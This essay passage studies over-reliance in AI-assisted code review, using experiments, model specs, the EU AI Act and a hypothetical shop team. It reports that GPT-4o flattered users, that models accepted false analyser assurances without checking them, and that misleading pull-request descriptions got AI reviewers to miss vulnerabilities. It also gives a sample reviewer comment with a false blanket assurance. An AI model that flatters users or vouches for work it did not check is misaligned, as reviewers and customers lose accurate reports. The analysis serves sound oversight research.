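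In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had caused ChatGPT to flatter users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, which skewed the model towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses.

### When the model trusts a tool

Models can over-rely too. A model reviewing code often receives reports from a static-analysis tool, which lists possible faults in the code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models notice when such a report is wrong.

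The study used pairs of functions (short pieces of a program) from real projects, one version with a security flaw and the other with the fix. A model had to judge whether each version was safe or vulnerable, using notes from an analyser built by Liu and Gao. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that the flawed version contained the check it lacked, or a false alarm that the fixed version lacked the check it had. The model could refute either kind by reading the code. For example, one false assurance cited a line that checked nothing.

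The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. But false alarms raised the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared from 67% with true notes to 79%, apparently because the alarms led it to look for the check, which it then found.

Liu and Gao then registered a prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances moved their verdicts towards "safe" by 11 percentage points on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by six. The share of flaws caught by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 fell by 19 percentage points each with false assurances. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven versions tested.

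The models seem to have missed false assurances mostly because they didn't check them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but as few as 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. A claim that a check is missing prompts the model to search for it, while a claim that the check exists gives the model a reason not to. People behave in much the same way when they don't read a gauge because an automated aid gave no warning.

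Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised the share of flaws caught from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% in a new set, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate step, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On unseen functions, it raised the share deepseek-chat caught from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and could also be due to chance.

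The study covers eleven model versions from four Chinese developers, tested on isolated functions with invented notes. Real tools make different mistakes, some of them harder to refute. The effect also varied between samples. On the final set of functions, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points to false assurances, a drop that could be due to chance, while a model that had resisted them earlier lost 11.

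Other evidence suggests that models defer to labels and descriptions as well as to tools. Liu and Gao describe a study in which labels such as "marked SAFE" shifted the security verdicts of all eight models tested. In another study, attackers refined misleading pull-request descriptions until reviewing systems missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. But a third study found that misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models.

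A person and a model can each rely on the other to have checked the work. Suppose a scanner wrongly reports that the shop's log contains no personal data. The model accepts this and raises no privacy concern, so Ines approves the change. When Mara corrects a typing error, the model reviews the code again, sees Ines's approval and approves it too. The record now shows a clean scan and two approvals, but nobody has opened the log.

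If the scanner's report is false for 10% of changes, and the model and Ines each independently catch 70% of false reports, then a false report gets past both of them in 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9% of changes. If each relies on the other to check the report, that rises to 10%, though the record looks the same in both cases.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules from February 2025, which include "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty". The uncertainty rule was only a guideline, the lowest level of authority, so other instructions could override it more easily than the sycophancy rule. A company that told its model to sound decisive might get fewer warnings when the model was unsure.

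Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), people should not rely solely on the model for legal, medical or financial advice. The model should help users handle things for themselves rather than make decisions for them, and it must not steer them by leaving out relevant facts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarifies how the model should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes matter for review. Mara's belief that the gift-card line is redundant is a false or unsupported premise, and a reviewer that can't see who reads the log should say so.

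Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution also says that Claude should express no more or less confidence than it has, give its honest opinion rather than tell people what they want to hear, and be truthful about what it did and didn't do.

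The two documents recommend much the same conduct on flattery and doubt, but Anthropic's test for reliance is harder to apply to a team. Mara might endorse leaving privacy checks to the model, while customers whose addresses leaked would not. A rule against flattering "the user" does not specify whose view should count when three colleagues disagree.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the company's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest scorer, also graded the answers. People had checked the grading rules against sample answers, but the grading could still have been biased toward the model's own style.

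These scores cover the whole Spec, with fewer than three conversations per point, so they don't measure how often a model flatters people or hides its doubts. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test used simple everyday requests and left out agents that work with tools, as many reviewing models now do. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules, with the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A team that needs its reviewer to disagree should therefore test it on a few changes with known faults, including some where the author insists that the code is fine.

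### One comment, written twice

Suppose the shop's reviewer has noticed the gift-card line and can't see a reason for it. It might write:

> Line 23 is redundant, since an earlier check already covers gift cards. You can safely delete it. Everything else looks great, Mara!

Or it might write:

> I'm not sure we still need line 23. No test fails when I remove it, and I found no other mention of gift cards in the two files you changed. I haven't read the payment code or found out why someone added the line. Tomas edited it last, so I'd ask him before deleting it. This review covers the date test and the refund call, but not who can read the log.

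The first version invites Mara to accept it. It doesn't point to the earlier check, so she would have to search for it. "Everything else looks great" is a false assurance about the whole change, including the log, and may lead Ines to skim it.

The second version could still be wrong about the line, but Mara can see how weak its evidence is. The tests may pass only because nobody wrote one for gift cards. She also learns whom to ask. The last sentence is the most useful for Ines because it keeps her from taking the lack of comments on the log as approval.

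The second comment is about three times as long, and people may stop reading if every comment looks like this. The reviewer could state its scope once, at the top of the review, and keep the individual comments short. The longer comment could also list tests that the model never ran, which would make it more misleading than the short one. The software should therefore fill in the files opened and the tests run from its own records.

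## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance, and who answers for the decision?

A well-worded comment makes a mistake easier to notice, but someone still has to look for it. Teams can encourage people to look by changing the review process, for example by deciding when they see the model's output and what they must do before accepting it. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on individuals making small decisions, so the results may not fully apply to teams.

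### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. People may simply adopt the machine's answer if they don't already have their own to compare it with.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested and explained an answer, but missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. In one design, participants were asked to answer before seeing the suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

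| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | none | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. It didn't improve accuracy overall, because people also used good suggestions less. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

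People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less with these designs and were slightly less keen to use it often, but those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a team that chooses the most popular design could easily choose a bad one.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups became much better at picking the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so how unequal the benefit is depends on whether the replacement must also be right.

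Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Forcing can fail if people treat it as a formality. For example, if Tomas has to type something before he can see the model's comments, he can just type "looks fine".

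Forcing questions also gave unclear results when people reviewed a language model's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o wrote for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained errors. Some participants answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and others did both or neither.

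According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the only significant difference was between those questions and the "what if" questions (p = 0.008), and neither kind differed significantly from having no questions. One of the paper's statistical models implies that the questions about assumptions halved the odds of accurate feedback. However, the researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round, because the same model implies that the tasks with errors were easier, when participants actually did worse on them. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a safeguard by its ratings.

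### Placement and role

A simpler measure is to show the model's output later. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products from their descriptions. They then saw four customer reviews and an AI summary, in one order or the other, and rated the product again after each.

In the paper's regression, a summary that came before the reviews moved people's opinion of the product about 0.9 points in the summary's direction on a five-point scale, while one that came after moved it about 0.4 points. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People usually rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had more influence on their opinion.

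Some of this difference may be sensible, because a summary adds little once someone has read similar opinions in full. The experiment also had no correct answers, so it measured influence rather than over-reliance. But it suggests that Ines should read Mara's code before a model's summary of it, so that she can notice that the summary leaves out the log.

The model's role can matter as well as its timing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Recommender*, 2024) had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone answered first, then got help from an AI in one of three roles, then answered again. As a recommender, the AI gave its own answer and highlighted words for and against it. As an analyst, it highlighted evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely. As a devil's advocate, it showed only evidence against the person's answer, even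 when the AI agreed with that answer.

People working alone were right about 80% of the time. When the AI was 90% accurate, final decisions were most accurate with the recommender. When the AI was 65% accurate, people over-relied less on the analyst and the devil's advocate than on the recommender. Final decisions in that case were most accurate with the analyst, but only its lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. The devil's advocate led people to reject more good advice, and they were reluctant to keep using it.

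These results are tentative. Each version had just over 20 participants, and the 90% accurate AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items. Ma and colleagues also counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if it didn't match the AI's advice. The AI only highlighted words, whereas a language model can produce fluent arguments for its answer.

Still, the results suggest that a model could have different roles for different kinds of comment. The shop's reviewer may be better than Tomas at date errors, so it could recommend a fix for those. It is worse at judging old code, so it could give evidence on both sides of the gift-card question.

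### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Adding an explanation often makes people accept more bad advice, even though it seems an obvious way to help them spot it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate how often a language model's answers were right.

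*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people support this, finding that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them was easier than solving the problem alone.

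Suppose Mara gets a comment from the model that line 23 is redundant because an earlier check covers gift cards. She has to search the code for that check, which might take ten minutes. If the comment has to link to the check, she can open it and see within a minute or two whether it covers gift cards. Under the checking rule from the flight-simulator discussion, a comment with a 2% chance of being wrong justified 4.8 minutes of checking, which is enough time to follow the link but not to search the code.

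A useful explanation therefore points to something Mara can inspect, such as a line of code, a failing test or a passage in the returns policy. Longer reasoning would give her more to check. Even a good reference helps her check only what the model mentions, so it wouldn't reveal the problem with the log.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a more demanding design, in which a language model gives the steps of its reasoning but leaves out the answer, so people have to work it out themselves. This suits a calculation better than a review, where the author needs to know exactly what the problem is.

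### Measures for the whole team

A team can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether screeners report them. The shop could test for omission errors by planting a fault in a copy of a change and withholding any comment from the model about it. To test for commission errors, it could post a false comment under the model's name. The software would have to reveal each test immediately after the review and keep planted code from being released.

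The experiments with physicians and programmers used planted errors to study over-reliance, but they didn't test whether planting errors regularly keeps people alert. It might, because reviewers have fewer chances to notice a miss as models improve, and planted errors would restore some of those chances. But reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors, or resent the tests.

A small team would be slow to learn how well its reviewers catch planted faults. At one test a week, 20 tests would take nearly five months. If Ines found 14 of the 20 faults, her true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. The shop could use such a result to spot a serious problem, but not to rank Ines against Tomas.

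Some developers already restrict AI reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 26% of developers had told an AI reviewer to change its tone or write less, and 11% had scaled it back. One said an autonomous reviewer "went nuts" and annoyed colleagues with how much it wrote. In the same survey, 45% frequently saw AI comments that the code's author hadn't answered, and 23% sometimes saw this when they thought a response was necessary.

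Limiting how many comments the model shows saves time but can hide real problems. Suppose the model writes six comments on a change and only one concerns a real fault. Showing three of them halves the reading time, but if the model ranks them no better than chance, it also hides the fault half the time. A limit therefore works only if the model ranks serious problems first.

Teams can also reserve careful human review for risky changes. The simplest way is to require it for a fixed list, such as changes to payments, customer data or access rights. Having the model rate the risk would be more flexible, but a change it interprets incorrectly could then get the least scrutiny. Kamalı and colleagues describe how such an error could spread. A model links a change to the wrong request, and the author approves the link without checking. The next summary is then wrong, and the software picks reviewers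 with the wrong expertise.

Training has a weaker record. In the flight simulator, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results from training in medicine without AI. In one trial, mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, but in another study, teaching medical students forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

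Personal accountability has some support from the simulated chemical plant study, in which people who expected feedback on their monitoring kept checking. This suggests reviewers should expect someone to look at how they review. Putting a name on an approval may have less effect if nobody looks at the approval again.

Much of this evidence comes from outside software review and often from outside language models:

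| Safeguard | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first, or waiting | Simulated AI, pictures of meals | Less use of good advice |
| Questions about the model's assumptions | GPT-4o's plans and drafts | Time to answer them |
| Showing the summary later | AI summaries of products, some edited by the researchers | Less help with getting started |
| Analyst or devil's advocate | Programs that classify news | Less use of a strong AI |
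| Explanations that are easy to check | AI decision aids | Work for the developer |
| Planted errors | Airport screening | Time and goodwill |
| Fewer comments | Developers' practice with AI reviewers | Hidden faults |
| Training and warnings | Flight simulator, medicine | Time, and little help with omissions |
| Feedback on one's own checking | Simulated chemical plant | Someone has to monitor it |

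An accuracy figure and traffic lights, shown together, helped physicians with ChatGPT's diagnoses. That combination has better evidence with a language model than anything in this table. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in language-model evidence for its own advice. Its warning about time pressure relies on a study of pathologists, and its warning about losing skills on a 1983 paper about industrial automation.

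### What the law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

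Organisations that use a high-risk system have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

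A model that comments on refund code probably isn't high-risk under the Act. But if the shop used an AI system to score how well Tomas and Ines review, that system could be high-risk, because the list includes systems that evaluate workers' performance. This is relevant to any company that plants errors to test its staff.

Asking overseers to stay aware of automation bias is sensible but unlikely to be enough. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid made mistakes but still followed most of its wrong instructions. The duties to give overseers authority and support could do more, if regulators interpret support to include time.

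### Who signs, and who pays for the review?

Some open-source projects have written their own rules on AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, which found that 118 had AI policies. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required people to disclose them and 74% required human involvement. Some projects reject AI-generated contributions altogether, while others accept them if a person understands, tests and maintains the code.

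Requiring "human involvement" is weaker than requiring a sign-off. Mara could satisfy a loose version of the rule by asking an agent for the code and submitting whatever it wrote. A sign-off rule should state what the person vouches for, such as having read every line and being able to explain it. The conferences discussed earlier similarly require reviewers to answer for what they submit.

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 people who review code, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of those surveyed, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Many objected less to the AI than to authors who left reviewers to do the explaining and testing. One said the problem arises "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour."

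The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers have to do because the author left out the purpose, the tests or a responsible owner. The team can lose time overall as a result. If an agent saves Mara an hour but Tomas and Ines each spend 40 minutes working out what her code is for, the team loses 20 minutes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses online discussions among programmers, explains that this takes so long because nobody formed an intention behind the code that reviewers could ask about.

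Reviewers said they would apply stricter standards to AI-written changes even when the automated tests passed. For a change described as only tidying the code without altering what it does, 52.3% would accept a person's version without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI's. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specified further *human* explanation.

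Many respondents already have entry conditions for AI-written changes. Two-thirds (66.5%) wanted the tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. When asked for a new team rule, 33.3% of the 171 who gave usable answers proposed requiring evidence suited to the change, such as a plan for undoing a database update. Another 17.5% proposed limiting volume, such as by capping the number of open AI-written pull requests per person, and 15.2% wanted risky changes to go to a suitable expert.

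These are opinions and reported habits, so they don't show that the rules would catch more faults. The sample may also lean towards people with strong views, because the researchers had email addresses for nearly 3,900 developers and received 261 responses, some of them through LinkedIn. But the survey is good evidence that many reviewers feel authors save time by making more work for them.

### Is the human approver just there to take the blame?

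A sign-off rule can seem to protect everyone except the person who signs. If a reviewer approves a pull request that leaks customers' addresses, the record shows the reviewer's name, even if a manager allowed only a few minutes to read the code. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The experiments on over-reliance strengthen this objection. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* draws on an experiment in which more than 500 people made hiring decisions with a simulated AI. It argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because the AI influences the human's decision. Kamalı and colleagues admit that their own design has this weakness, since people may approve a model's work without properly checking it. If most people would have missed the problem under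 the same conditions, blaming Tomas won't prevent similar mistakes.

The best reply is that without a human approver, nobody would have the duty to refuse a bad change, or to explain in March why it went through. Having to sign also gives Tomas a reason to ask for more time. But this works only if he can refuse without a penalty, has time to read the code and can get the facts he needs. If any of these conditions isn't met, the person who set his workload should answer for the approval too.

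I think this reply answers the objection only for teams that meet those conditions. A team can check whether it meets them by comparing the number of approvals it expects with the hours it provides for them. It can also split the responsibility. Mara would answer for understanding her change, Tomas and Ines for the parts they say they read, and their manager for the workload and the model's settings.

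Sign-offs should state what the reviewer checked, because "Approved" gives the shop very little information. If a sign-off reads "I checked the date test and the refund call but not the log", Ines knows what still needs reading, and Tomas answers only for what he could control.

### A protocol for one pull request

Suppose Mara submits her forty lines again, and the shop uses the measures with the best support. The times are invented but plausible:

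| Step | Total minutes |
|---|---|
| Software compares the change with a fixed list of risky areas. It touches refunds, so two people must review it. | 0 |
| Mara writes down what the change is for, what she tested and what she is unsure about. | 5 |
| Tomas and Ines each read the code and save their findings. The software hides the model's comments and each colleague's findings until both have finished. | 20 |
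| The software shows up to five comments from the model, each with a link to its evidence. Tomas checks them. | 10 |
| After Mara's corrections, Tomas and Ines read the new version and sign for what they checked. | 6 |
| Total | 41 |

If a comment from the model would remove existing code, Mara must also wait for whoever last edited that code, in this case Tomas. Tomas finds the date error in his own reading, and Ines finds the log. The model then flags the date error too and marks the gift-card line as redundant. Tomas rejects the second comment and explains why, so everyone learns what the line is for.

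A quick review, in which the model comments first and two people skim the code, might take eight minutes. The protocol therefore costs 33 minutes more. In the earlier example of two reviewers, both missed 36.5% of unflagged bugs when the model's comments narrowed their attention, and 9% when they read everything independently. If the protocol achieves the full improvement, it catches another 27.5% of unflagged bugs. It pays for itself when

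q × 0.275 × L > 33

where q is the chance that the change contains a serious bug the model doesn't flag, and L is the loss from that bug in minutes. If the bug would cost 300 minutes of repairs, q has to be above 40%, which is far too high for most changes. If it would cost 3,000 minutes, as a leak of customers' data easily could, q only has to be above 4%.

The shop should therefore use the protocol only for risky changes. If five of its 40 monthly changes are risky, full reviews for those and quick ones for the rest would take 485 minutes a month, compared with 1,640 for full reviews of all 40.

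Nobody has tested these steps together, and they can't supply knowledge that the reviewers lack. If Ines were on holiday, her replacement might still miss the problem with the log. The shop could fix that by adding the log to its list of risky areas, with a note saying who can read it.
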